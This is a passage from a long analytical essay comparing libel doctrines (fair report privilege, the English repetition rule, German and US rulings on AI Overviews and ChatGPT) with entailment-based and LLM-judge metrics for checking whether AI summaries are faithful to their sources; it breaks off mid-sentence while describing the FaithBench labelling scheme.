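The court compared the articles with May's statements rather than with what had happened that night. The newspapers won because a "rough-and-ready" summary of what the official said was enough if it was substantially correct. Under Massachusetts law, the privilege can still apply even if the person making the report knows that the official's statement is false.

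The articles were imprecise in places. According to the opinion, Yohe's wife had reported 400 rounds of ammunition, but the Townsend Times article, which the opinion reprints, mentioned 500. It is unclear whether the police chief or the reporter introduced the difference, and the court did not comment on it.

Torruella also quotes the test Massachusetts courts use for a fair report, which is essentially the gist test from *Masson* and compares the report with "the precise truth". In this setting, the precise truth is what the official said, so courts have already applied the gist test to summaries by comparing them with the source rather than the facts.

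Some features of the privilege do not carry over to AI summaries. It covers official business, so it would not protect a summary of an ordinary magazine article. Courts also consider the reporter's motives. According to the Digital Media Law Project, they are much more forgiving of an honest mistake in condensing a complex document than of selective quotation that looks malicious. Motive matters when a court is deciding who should pay, but a criterion for AI summaries can leave it out because the reader learns the wrong thing either way.

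### The English repetition rule

English law also has a repetition rule, which treats a person who repeats a libel as if they had made the allegation directly. The Defamation Act 2013 requires a claimant to show serious harm to their reputation, and newspapers sued by Bruno Lachaux over articles about him argued that the rule should not affect that question. In *Lachaux v Independent Print Ltd and another*, Sumption (2019) rejected the argument for the UK Supreme Court, saying that nothing in the Act had abolished or limited the rule. He quoted an earlier judge, Lord Reid, who said that repeating a libel was "just as bad as making the statement directly".

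Under the rule, a court in a libel case treats "A neighbour says that Smith stole the money" as an accusation that Smith stole the money. The sentence is literally true if the neighbour said it, but a publisher who wants to rely on truth as a defence has to prove the theft.

The Court of Appeal applied this rule in *Stern v Piper*, where the alleged libel consisted entirely of quotations from a document prepared for a debt case. The publishers tried to prove the allegations true by relying on the document rather than proving the facts behind it, and the court struck out their defence. Simon Brown, one of the judges, explained that without the rule, a jury could find such a report true. The rule therefore bars a conclusion that jurors might otherwise find natural.

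Two years later, the same court rejected a subtler version of the defence. Standard Chartered Bank faced a claim over allegations of money laundering, and it wanted to show that there had at least been reasonable grounds for suspicion. Its lawyer argued that a defendant who said he suspected someone because a reliable person had told him so could justify the remark by proving what that person said. Hirst (1998), in *Shah & Anor v Standard Chartered Bank*, held that a defendant had to justify the words by the underlying facts, not by a second-hand report of them. He added that the rule spares courts long investigations into whether the sources of hearsay were reliable.

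England and the United States therefore start from much the same rule, and both make exceptions. Hirst mentions that a privilege may protect a publisher in special circumstances. Under the repetition rule, accuracy to the source is not in itself a defence, but the fair report privilege makes it one.

The repetition rule protects the person accused, who is harmed whether the writer invented the accusation or copied it correctly. It is not a good guide to whether a summary is accurate, because under it, a correct account of a prosecutor's opening speech would be an error if the defendant turned out to be innocent.

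### Which comparison to use for AI summaries

The Yohe case shows how comparing a summary with its source can give a different result from comparing it with the facts. Suppose the hospitals were right and a model summarises the Townsend Times article.

| Summary | Compared with the article | Compared with the facts |
|---|---|---|
| "Police said the man was drunk and suicidal." | Accurate | Police did say this, but they were wrong |
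| "The man was drunk and suicidal." | Turns the police account into plain fact | False |
| "The man was neither drunk nor suicidal." | Contradicts the article | True |

The first summary is faithful to a mistaken source. The third silently corrects the source, like the Ebola summary that replaced an article's misprinted date with the right one.

A criterion for summaries should compare them with the source. People who ask for a summary want to know what is in the document, and they generally take the summary to be a report of it, much as readers take quotation marks to enclose a speaker's words. Comparing a summary with the facts can also excuse a bad one by luck. The trial judge in *Price* found the clip substantially true because the preacher was rich, so the same misreading of his sermon would have counted as an error if he had been poor. The checker also normally has the source, whereas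 finding out whether it is true may take an investigation.

A checker has to compare a summary with the text it is supposed to summarize. A faithful summary of ABC's original broadcast would include the claim that Price boasted about his mansion. The mistake would be ABC's, and a checker could find it only by going back to the sermon or the later apology. If the model presented the same claim as a summary of the sermon, the mistake would be in the summary.

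Some users need both comparisons, particularly if they are going to act on what they read. If a medical leaflet misprints a dose, a faithful summary of it could still hurt a patient. Publishers who repeat an accusation in England also need to know whether they could prove it, even if the summary reports the accuser accurately. Anyone reading a summary without attribution, such as the second one in the table, needs both comparisons too, because it presents the source's claim as a fact.

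A model that notices a probable mistake in its source can report what the source says and openly correct it, as in "The article dates the approval to 2018, but the vaccine was approved in 2019." A checker can compare the first date with the article and the second with the approval records. Under the evaluator prompt in *Averaging Bias*, the whole sentence would still fail because the second date is not in the source. A usable criterion should allow such a correction as long as readers can tell that it does not come from the source.

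## How courts have ruled on AI-generated summaries

Courts have dealt with only a few AI-generated summaries, and judges have rarely had to decide whether one changed its source's meaning. Most cases involved an accusation the software had invented, so the parties argued about who was responsible for the text, whether anyone had believed it, and whether the company was at fault. Only a German case about cosmetic surgery depended on how readers would understand a badly worded description.

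### A badly worded operation in Frankfurt

Google's AI Overviews use a language model to summarize web pages in a short text above the ordinary search results. In 2025, a group of plastic surgeons objected to the overview for "penis enlargement". According to the marketing news site PPC Land, it described an operation in which the internal part of the organ "is severed and moved to the outside". Surgeons actually cut only the ligaments that hold the organ in place and leave the erectile tissue intact. The plaintiffs said the sentence would frighten patients away.

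The Frankfurt Regional Court refused to ban the text on 10 September 2025. Bullet points below the disputed sentence explained that surgeons loosen the retaining ligaments in a procedure called ligamentolysis. The judges thought that readers of the whole overview would understand what happens in the operation, so they held that the overview was "ultimately not false".

This approach is close to the gist test, but the court compared the overview with surgical practice. The result did not depend on whether the overview's source pages described the operation correctly, so the court did not decide whether the overview was faithful to them.

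The ruling is lenient toward Google. The court said health information must be especially accurate and clear, but a text that gives an alarming description before the correct one is not very clear. Readers have to work out that the bullet point explains the earlier sentence rather than describing a second step in the operation, and some will stop reading before they reach it. The decision is easier to defend as a refusal to ban the text than as an endorsement of the summary, because any competent editor would have corrected the sentence.

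The surgeons sued under a competition statute that forbids dominant companies to obstruct other businesses unfairly, rather than for libel. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that they saw falling click numbers as harm to their business. The judges accepted that an objectively wrong overview could break that law. The surgeons therefore lost because of what the text meant, in a claim that did not depend on damage to reputation. That is encouraging for a criterion that must also cover texts that defame nobody, such as medical leaflets.

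### Invented connections in Munich

In LG München I (2026), one of Munich's regional courts ruled on 28 May in a case brought by a publishing house, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When people typed the shop's name into Google, the search box suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"). In January 2026, that search produced an overview that began by confirming that the shop was known for dubious business practices. The overview linked the shop to two other companies and to "subscription traps", in which customers unknowingly sign up for paid subscriptions. It also said the shop operated under different names to make itself harder to trace.

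A second overview, six days later, treated the shop's name as another name for one of those companies. It described surprise bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many recipients could not remember.

The publishers told the court they had nothing to do with either company. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. One of the companies had a name similar to the shop's, which probably explains the mix-up. Later overviews included a note not to confuse the two.

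The court compared the overview with the linked pages to decide whose statement the overview was. Google argued that it merely displayed other people's information, which under German case law would have made it liable only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. The judges disagreed because the model had organised and evaluated the material in its own words and, most importantly, because the overview contained claims that were on none of the linked pages. They added that Google could have checked the overview against those pages without contacting the people who wrote them. This amounts to a faithfulness check, which Google had not done even after the publishers complained.

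The court decided whether the text was unlawful by comparing it with the facts. The publishers submitted an affidavit that they had no connection with the two companies, and Google offered no real evidence against it. Google cited hostile customer reviews to support some of the other accusations, such as ignoring letters and failing to unlock digital content that customers had paid for. The judges replied that even if individual reviews contained these accusations, Google still had to show that they were true. Agreement with a source was no defence, as under the English repetition rule, so a checker that tested only whether the text matched its sources might have passed some of the sentences that the court banned.

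One part of the judgment comes closer to the distortion of a real source. The customer reviews Google produced in its defence could not support the claim about subscription traps, because the customers had complained about poor service and the handling of orders and subscriptions, not about signing up unknowingly. Turning complaints about service and handling into a claim of unknowing sign-ups would be a material change on almost any view, but the court did not find that the model had drawn on these reviews.

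The court rejected a complaint about another accusation, that the publishers worked with a debt-collection firm. It did not consider the accusation damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had not shown that it was false. A faithfulness check would have tested only whether the linked pages contained the accusation, regardless of how damaging it was.

The judges interpreted the overviews much as an American court would, by asking what an unbiased and sensible audience would take them to mean. Under their rule, a court can ban an implied claim only if it is factual and the text forces readers to infer it. Otherwise, writers would have to foresee and reject every possible inference. The owner of the Harbour Grill might therefore lose, because a court could decide that the summary didn't force readers to conclude that the inspector had closed the restaurant, even though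 most of them would.

The court mentioned this rule when it rejected a further complaint that Google had accused the publishers of selling subscriptions and collecting debts in a dubious way. It held that neither overview contained such a statement and that readers could at most infer it. Yet the first overview, which LG München I reproduces, ends by warning readers about a known scam of exactly this kind, in almost the same words as the complaint. The judges may have taken the line to describe the scam in general and not the publishers, but they did not say so and may have missed the line.

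The ruling is a preliminary injunction that carries fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. According to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), Google said in June that it would appeal. No decision on the appeal seems to have been reported.

### What a warning does to the reader's understanding

Google also argued in Munich that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges compared these users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. Under German law, a publisher can be liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if readers could have learned more from the article inside. In PPC Land's translation, the court found the overview "comprehensible in and of itself" and saw no hint in the text that the information might be unreliable. It said overviews would be much less useful if people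 had to check every link.

This is consistent with the Frankfurt ruling. The surgeons lost that case because the overview itself included the correction, where readers would see it. In Munich, readers could have discovered the mistake only by leaving the overview and investigating.

A Georgia court had taken a different view of warnings a year earlier, in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT said the complaint accused Mark Walters of fraud and embezzlement. The lawsuit made no accusations against Walters, a radio host and spokesman for the foundation.

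Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Georgia law required Walters to show that a reader could reasonably understand the text as "describing actual facts" about him. In May 2025, the court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood it that way. Riehl had seen ChatGPT make things up before, and OpenAI had repeatedly warned him that it might. He also knew that the version he was using had a cutoff date earlier than the lawsuit. He established that the accusation was false within an hour and a half.

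This is the only case here in which someone asked a model to summarise a particular document, and it could have produced a ruling on gist. But the accusation was so unlike anything in the complaint that comparing the two closely would have added nothing.

The Georgia court also imagined an unusually well-informed reasonable reader, one who knew what Riehl knew. In *Masson*, the Supreme Court had instead imagined an ordinary reader of The New Yorker, with no special knowledge of how Janet Malcolm had put her quotations together. Under the Georgia court's approach, the same ChatGPT summary might have counted as defamatory if a less experienced person had asked for it. That approach makes some sense for a text with a single reader, but it does little to help a developer who has to judge a summary without knowing who will see it.

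The law professor Eugene Volokh has argued that a text can be defamatory despite a known risk of error. This seems right, because an employer who reads that an applicant embezzled money may turn the applicant down to be safe, even if they suspect the software is wrong. Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that lawsuits of this kind are moot if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability.

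The Georgia court also blurred the difference between understanding a text and believing it. Riehl understood that the summary accused Walters of embezzlement, but he didn't accept it without checking. A general warning can make readers trust a summary less, but it rarely changes what they take the summary to mean, because it doesn't identify which sentence is wrong or give what the source said instead.

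A more specific note, like the one in *Masson* about conversations reconstructed from memory, can change the meaning. A notice that a chatbot sometimes makes mistakes gives no comparable guidance, so a criterion for material change should ignore such notices. Otherwise, Apple's warning that summarization may change the meaning of headlines would excuse every garbled headline it accompanies.

Walters tried to use the warnings against OpenAI. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes his argument that a defendant could hardly have shown "more awareness that it was circulating false information". The court rejected this argument. Goldman's extracts from the order show that it held that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake. Under Walters's theory, any developer that ran a language model would be liable for its errors, however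 much care it took.

Walters lost on other grounds too. He had no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. The court classed him as a public figure, so he also had to prove actual malice, and he did not rebut an expert's evidence that OpenAI had made great efforts to reduce such errors. He admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. He would have lost even if the court had decided that Riehl's reading of the summary was defamatory, so the court's comments on disclaimers are a weak guide to how a closer case would end.

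### Suits that have not settled the meaning

The American case with the most serious accusations is still at an early stage. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists 22 outputs from Google's AI tools between August and October 2025 that Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says are defamatory. They include claims that he committed sexual assault, stalked an ex-wife who does not exist and shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says the software also made up the sources it cited. If so, a checker would have no source text to compare with the outputs and could only mark them as unsupported.

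Google asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Starbuck had not alleged enough facts about who received the statements, actual malice or damage. It has not argued that the outputs are true, and for that motion it assumed that AI output can be defamatory. Adams, a Delaware judge, denied the motion on 24 July 2026. At that stage she had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations as true and needed only to find that he could conceivably win, so her decision does not establish what any of the outputs meant or whether Google was at fault.

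Starbuck alleges that the statements reached 2,843,917 users, a figure that came from Google's own AI. Google replied that the figure is unreliable, since Starbuck's whole case is that the AI gets facts about him wrong. Starbuck also alleges that one person who approached him "expressed belief" that he took part in the 2021 Capitol riot, because of what a Google AI tool had produced. If he can prove this, his case will involve a reader who, unlike Riehl, believed the AI's output. Google says that a disclaimer covers its AI tools, but Starbuck's complaint does not mention one.

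Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck's suit against Google can now go forward, and that he earlier brought and dropped a similar case over a Meta chatbot.

*Wolf River Electric v. Google* involves an error more like the one in Munich. The company, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued in 2025 over a claim in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing it for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued several solar lenders, but not Wolf River. On that account, the model attached a real accusation to the wrong company, and comparing the overview with the lawsuit would expose the mistake. The case had not reached trial by late 2025.

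Lawsuits are a poor sample of the errors in AI summaries, so the shortage of rulings on distorted sources doesn't show that such distortions are rare. People are much more likely to sue over an invented crime than over a summary that merges two investigations or drops a qualification. Smaller changes are also harder to notice, because the summary still resembles its source. Riehl was suspicious of what ChatGPT told him about Walters and soon found that it was false. If ChatGPT had named the right parties but presented one of the complaint's allegations as an established fact, he would have had less reason to check, and there might never have been a case.

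## How entailment-based metrics judge a summary

Developers use software to check the summaries that models write. Much of this software relies on *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another. An NLI model reads a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and estimates how likely the premise is to entail the hypothesis, contradict it, or do neither. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to check faithfulness, in which the source is the premise and the generated text is the hypothesis.

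### Three probabilities for each pair of texts

Suppose the premise is "The International Criminal Court has issued a warrant for Netanyahu's arrest." An NLI model might produce probabilities like these, which are invented:

| Hypothesis | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A court wants Netanyahu arrested." | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| "Netanyahu is under arrest." | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
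| "The court refused to issue a warrant." | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.97 |

The claim that Netanyahu is under arrest is neutral because a warrant neither establishes an arrest nor rules one out. NLI models learn these distinctions from large collections of sentence pairs that people have labelled.

Many faithfulness metrics use only the entailment probability, so a neutral sentence counts against a summary just as a contradiction does. This is reasonable, since either can mislead a reader. But "neutral" covers both serious and trivial additions. If the summary added that the court sits in The Hague, which the article did not mention, that addition would be neutral too but would mislead nobody. The probabilities cannot separate it from the false news of an arrest, because they measure the model's confidence that the source supports a sentence and not how much an unsupported sentence matters.

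### From sentence pairs to a whole summary

The first attempts to check summaries this way went badly, and in one test an off-the-shelf NLI model did only slightly better than chance. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) attributed the poor results to giving whole articles to models that had been trained on pairs of sentences. In their example, a model put the probability that a news story entailed a three-sentence summary at 0.91, although nothing in the story supported the summary's last sentence. When they compared that sentence with each sentence of the story separately, the highest probability was 0.04.

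SummaC therefore scores every source sentence against every summary sentence, keeps the best score for each summary sentence, and averages the results. If *E[i, j]* is the probability that source sentence *i* entails summary sentence *j*, and the summary has *N* sentences, then:

*score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ E[i, j]*

Suppose a model summarised the Harbour Grill story in three sentences and invented the last one. The scores might look like this:

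| Source sentence | "An inspector visited the Harbour Grill." | "The restaurant closed on Wednesday." | "The inspector ordered the closure." |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inspector visited on Monday after a complaint about noise. | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| She found nothing wrong. | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| The restaurant closed on Wednesday for a planned refurbishment. | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| **Best score** | **0.98** | **0.97** | **0.09** |

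The summary scores (0.98 + 0.97 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.68. The developer chooses a cut-off, and any summary below it counts as unfaithful. A ten-sentence summary with the same invented sentence and nine others at 0.98 would score 0.89, so a longer summary can more easily pass the cut-off despite containing a false sentence.

Deleting the invented sentence raises the three-sentence summary's score to 0.975, but the remaining two sentences could still lead readers to connect the visit with the closure. The source sentence "She found nothing wrong" would correct that impression, but it doesn't affect the score because it isn't the best match for anything in the summary.

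The original summary, that the restaurant closed two days after an inspector visited in response to a complaint, would probably fail under SummaC, but for the wrong reason. It combines facts from two source sentences, and neither supports it alone. A fair summary that the restaurant "passed an inspection two days before closing for a planned refurbishment" would have the same problem. Laban and colleagues recognised this weakness in handling fused sentences. They tried comparing each summary sentence with two neighbouring source sentences at a time, which worked about as well as using single sentences. Using neighbouring pairs would not help here, because the visit and the closure are in the story's first and third sentences.

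The SummaC paper tests its method on six collections of news summaries that people had already labelled. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries that a metric passes and the share of unfaithful ones it catches. Guessing gives 50%. An NLI model that read the whole article at once scored 61.3%, and the SummaC method scored 72.1%. A trained version, which used all the scores in each column instead of only the highest, scored 74.4%.

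### Checking each claim against the whole document

Later metrics no longer split the source into sentences. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced small models that take a document and one sentence of the summary as input and label the sentence either supported or unsupported by the document.

The paper illustrates the difficulty with an interview about airlines. According to a model's one-sentence summary, some airlines say they can't control the weather or labor problems, and experts disagree with them. In the interview, the critic accepts that airlines can't control the weather and objects only to the excuse about labor. The summary makes four claims, and the interview supports all of them except the claim that experts disagree about the weather. To find the error, a checker has to separate the claims and combine remarks from different parts of the conversation.

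To train models to combine evidence from more than one sentence, the MiniCheck team had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact in a claim followed only from two sentences taken together. GPT-4 then wrote new versions that left out one of the two sentences, so the claim was no longer supported. A model trained on these examples cannot do well by looking for a single matching sentence.

On a benchmark of ten datasets, the best MiniCheck model had a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 67.9% for the simple SummaC scheme. Running MiniCheck on the 13,000 test examples cost 24 cents, while running GPT-4 cost $107. The 74.7% is not comparable with SummaC's earlier 74.4%, because the datasets were different and SummaC's developers had tuned the cut-off for each dataset.

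A checker that processes the whole restaurant story can combine the first and third sentences, which together support the one-sentence summary. It should therefore pass the summary, which SummaC would probably have failed. This is a better judgment of entailment, but it removes the only basis SummaC had for flagging a misleading sentence.

The standard matters even more when developers use entailment to guide the writing. Harary and colleagues trained a model to check unfinished sentences, and used it to lower the probability of any next word that the source did not support. For example, if a summariser was about to give a goalkeeper the wrong first name, the check steered it to the right one. With this check, a model with 3 billion parameters produced summaries as faithful as those of an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. But the check would not steer a summariser away from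 the insinuation about the Harbour Grill, because the source supports every word of it.

### LLM judges and the current leaders

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to rate another model's output. It can read a long source, explain its verdict and follow instructions about what counts as an error. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe how researchers moved from counting shared words to NLI and question-answering methods, and then to LLM judges. They also found that LLM judges were systematically biased when they assessed their own summaries.

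In 2026, the leading methods are strong LLM judges and small models trained on their output. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds on 12 datasets, including news summaries, meeting summaries and answers based on retrieved documents, using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful claims. The paper's own model, also called FaithLens, has 8 billion parameters and learned partly from another model's explanations. It scored 86.4, compared with 86.1 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 80.7 for MiniCheck and 75.6 for AlignScore, a leading specialised checker from 2023.

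A difference of 0.3 points between the top two is too small to settle which is better. An earlier review of the same benchmarks found that 9.1% of the examples were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabeled. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version, but some doubtful labels probably remain. The difference in cost is much clearer. Checking 1,200 examples cost about 10 cents with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

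Some more recent judges did well in a September 2026 study, though it did not use summaries. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had models turn short data records into sentences, then compared judges' faithfulness scores with their own on a scale from 1 to 5. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones; a kappa of 1 is perfect agreement. On 108 examples not used to tune the judges' prompt, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.755 and two settings of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.739 and 0.750. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 0.350, down from 0.555 on the tuning examples, so testing it only on those would have greatly overstated its reliability.

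Some records in that study were deliberately false, which helps separate faithfulness from factuality. One dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true date. This is the same silent correction as in the Ebola example, and a faithfulness judge should mark it wrong. Kimi K3, the judge the researchers relied on most, gave higher scores than the human annotators overall, by 0.35 points when the record was true but only 0.16 when it was false. The effect is small, but it suggests that a judge's score for agreement with the source can depend partly on whether the source is true.

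Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, found that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the existing human labels 86% to 89% of the time on two sets of news summaries. Two people then re-examined cases of disagreement. When both models agreed with each other but not with the label, their final decision favored the models in 71% of cases on one dataset and 87% on the other. These figures may overstate how often the models were right, because the two reviewers were members of the research team and could see each model's reasons, while the original labels came without any.

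Smaller judges make more mistakes. In *Averaging Bias*, one person labelled 492 summary sentences. Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge tested, disagreed with those labels on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the dataset. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%.

These agreement figures don't show whether a judge gives more weight to more serious errors. Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, tested this indirectly by inserting eight kinds of error into news summaries and examining how two small judges arrived at their ratings. One of them, Themis, typically gave 2 out of 5 when a name was wrong or a negation reversed the meaning, 3 when a number or date was wrong, and 4 when a verb was in the wrong tense. These ratings rank severity by the type of error rather than its consequences. Changing "every twelve hours" to "every two hours" in a medical leaflet is a number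 error, but it could do far more harm than getting the manufacturer's name wrong.

### A "generic reader" is not a reasonable reader

Si and colleagues define a claim as faithful if a "generic reader" would affirm that, according to the document, it is true. Libel law also relies on an imagined reader, but that reader has different information and answers a different question.

The generic reader has the document and the claim side by side, and only has to decide whether the document supports the claim. If the claim is that the Harbour Grill closed two days after an inspector's visit, this reader would check the dates and say yes. The reasonable reader in a libel case sees only what was published, and the court asks what that person would come away believing. People usually read a summary instead of its source, so they are much more like the court's reader.

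### The *Masson* passages, tested by entailment

The six passages in *Masson* show how much this difference matters. The entailment verdicts below are reasoned from the definition, not measured with any metric. The premise is what Masson said on the tapes, and the hypothesis is the content of what Malcolm printed.

| Printed words | Do the tapes entail them? | Could a jury find a material change? |
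|---|---|---|
| "it sounded better" | No, he said he "just liked it" | No |
| "he had the wrong man" | Yes, if each sentence is checked separately | Yes |
| "I don't know why I put it in" | No, he gave a reason | Yes |
| "like an intellectual gigolo" | No | Yes |
| "the greatest analyst who ever lived" | No | Yes |
| "a place of sex, women, fun" | Probably not, since his remark about women may not have concerned the house | Yes, but a closer question |

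Although entailment would flag five of the six passages and the Supreme Court sent five of the six to a jury, the two tests give different results for two of the passages.

An entailment metric would raise a false alarm on "It sounded better." A person can like a name because it belonged to his grandfather without caring how it sounds, so the tape neither supports nor contradicts the printed reason. A real NLI model might pass the quotation because the phrases are so similar, but that would be a mistake by the metric's own standard. The Court reached its result by deciding that the reason did not matter, and an entailment metric has no way to make that judgment.

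SummaC's sentence-by-sentence check would miss a real change in the "he had the wrong man" passage. Eissler's advice and Masson's reply are both on the tapes, so each would have a near-perfect match, even though Malcolm cut Eissler's offer from between them.

A checker could catch this if somebody first wrote out what the shortened exchange implies, that Masson called himself the wrong man to do the honorable thing. The tapes do not entail that sentence, just as the restaurant story does not entail "The inspector's visit led to the closure." Entailment can therefore detect a false implication once it is stated, but an ordinary metric skips the first step of the legal test, which is working out what a reader would infer. An LLM judge that reads the whole exchange might notice the problem without that help, though it is less likely to look for it if the prompt asks only about stated facts.

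The tests give the same result for "I don't know why I put it in", because Masson said on tape that he put the remark in because it was true. They also give the same result for "intellectual gigolo", but this is weaker evidence for entailment than it seems, because the reasons differ. The metric would flag the phrase because the tapes do not support it, and would flag an unsupported compliment too. The Court cared because the phrase suggested that Masson had sold his integrity.

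### How closely the scores follow human judgement

Researchers usually test a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings, often using Spearman correlation. Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Three recent studies got very different results, partly because their human raters judged different things.

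In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (July 2026) had three language models summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. A small natural language inference (NLI) model estimated the probability that the trial record entailed each sentence of a summary, and the summary's score was the average. One annotator rated 51 of the summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness, including factual accuracy, safety information and unsupported claims.

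The entailment score had a correlation of 0.304 with the combined human rating. With so few summaries, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.53, so the true relationship could be moderate or almost nonexistent. For unsupported claims, which the annotator rated as the worst problem, the correlation was effectively zero (−0.058).

This is surprising, because entailment is meant to detect unsupported claims. Williams suggests that a plausible claim can get a normal entailment score as long as it does not contradict the record, but a working NLI model should classify such a claim as neutral and give it a low entailment probability. This particular model may be at fault instead. It had to compare single sentences with a whole trial record, the kind of mismatch that Laban and colleagues had warned about, and its average entailment scores were only 0.16 to 0.25. The annotator's average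 ratings on the other five aspects were all at least 2.29 out of 3, so the model was probably failing to recognise many sentences that the record supported.

Williams used the same metric to test whether giving the models related medical abstracts made their summaries more faithful. The average entailment score rose by 0.0125, which was statistically significant because the test compared 1,800 pairs of summaries. But since the metric could not detect the most common problem in the annotated sample, such a small rise is weak evidence that the summaries became more faithful.

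**Hotel descriptions.** Entailment did much better in *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, July 2025), which examined the short "highlights" that a model writes from hotel descriptions for a travel site. Each of 120 highlights had 19 to 22 usable human judgements, and the study compared each metric with the percentage of people who saw an error. The correlation was 0.67 for a recent NLI model but only 0.08 for an older one, so a result for one NLI model may not hold for another.

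Counting the words that a highlight shared with its description scored 0.63, nearly as good as the best NLI model. This probably works because an invented attraction usually adds words that aren't in the description. Word counts would be a poor way to find subtler changes. All the important words in the printed "wrong man" exchange were on the tapes, and a missing "not" barely changes the count.

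The LLM judges in this study looked unreliable, but they can't be compared directly with NLI because Schmidtová and colleagues gave them a harder task on different data. The judges had to mark the exact words that were wrong in 496 highlights. GPT-4o marked far too many errors and o3-mini far too few. The human marks were also poor. Only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks, and experts who reviewed a sample found no error in slightly over half of the marked passages. On the shorter descriptions, GPT-4o's marks agreed with one set of human marks better than a second set of human marks did. The study is good evidence that a recent NLI model can follow human judgement on short texts, but weak evidence that NLI is better than an LLM judge, especially as all the judges it tested are now old.

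Schmidtová and colleagues also asked how much each error would harm the business, which is close to asking whether it was material. Of 60 marked passages, 32 were not really errors, 13 were unlikely to draw complaints, and 13 might lead a guest to complain. Only 2 were serious enough that a guest would probably want compensation or the company's reputation would be at risk. The researchers also told annotators not to count praise such as "a local gem" as an error, even when the description did not support it. A strict entailment test would flag that phrase, although few travellers would take it as a factual claim.

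Some unsupported statements don't exaggerate, because they express what the speaker only implied. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (April 2026), Han, Shin and colleagues had five models interpret 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers, in one sentence each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the interpretations, and trained raters scored 60 of them for accuracy, nuance and coherence, with three raters for each.

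One interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot." A model wrote that the interviewer was astonished, and the human raters gave this an average of 4.89 out of 5. The judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because it introduced information "not explicitly stated". The interviewer didn't explicitly state astonishment, but anyone who heard the remark would have understood it. In *Masson*, the Supreme Court treated tone as part of what a quotation conveys, so a test based on meaning should accept this interpretation.

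The judge also made the opposite mistake. A model concluded from the words "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave this conclusion a 5 for faithfulness, while the human raters gave it 2.22. The conclusion stayed on the topic of teaching, but the excerpt hardly supported it.

Han and colleagues chose these examples because the disagreements were among the largest, so they do not show how often such mistakes happen. The human score also combined three qualities, only one of which was close to faithfulness. When the researchers ranked the five models by average score, the correlation between the judge's faithfulness ratings and human ratings of accuracy was 0.21, but five models are too few to show much. The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from 2024, and a newer one might recognise astonishment. But even a very capable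 judge could mark the right interpretation as an error if given a prompt as strict as the one in *Averaging Bias*.

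## How human raters judge a summary, and how errors add up

Researchers test faithfulness metrics by treating human labels as the right answers, so a metric that catches an error the raters missed is marked wrong. This probably happens fairly often. When two reviewers re-examined disputed labels for Atasoy and colleagues, they agreed with the language models in most cases.

Depending on the study, raters mark whatever the source doesn't support or score the whole summary. Researchers then combine the raters' answers into one label, usually faithful or unfaithful, and the rule they choose can change the result. *Averaging Bias* gives two examples in its appendix. In SummEval, a collection of news summaries, raters scored consistency from 1 to 5, and benchmarks count a summary as faithful only if every rater gave it a 5. For FRANK, a similar collection, benchmarks use the majority's answer.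 If two raters find no fault in a summary and a third finds a small one, the summary is unfaithful under the first rule and faithful under the second.

### Labels for the grey area

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, gave their raters more than two labels to choose from. They collected 660 summaries, ten models' versions of each of 66 short passages. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, highlighted every suspect phrase and gave it one of three labels:

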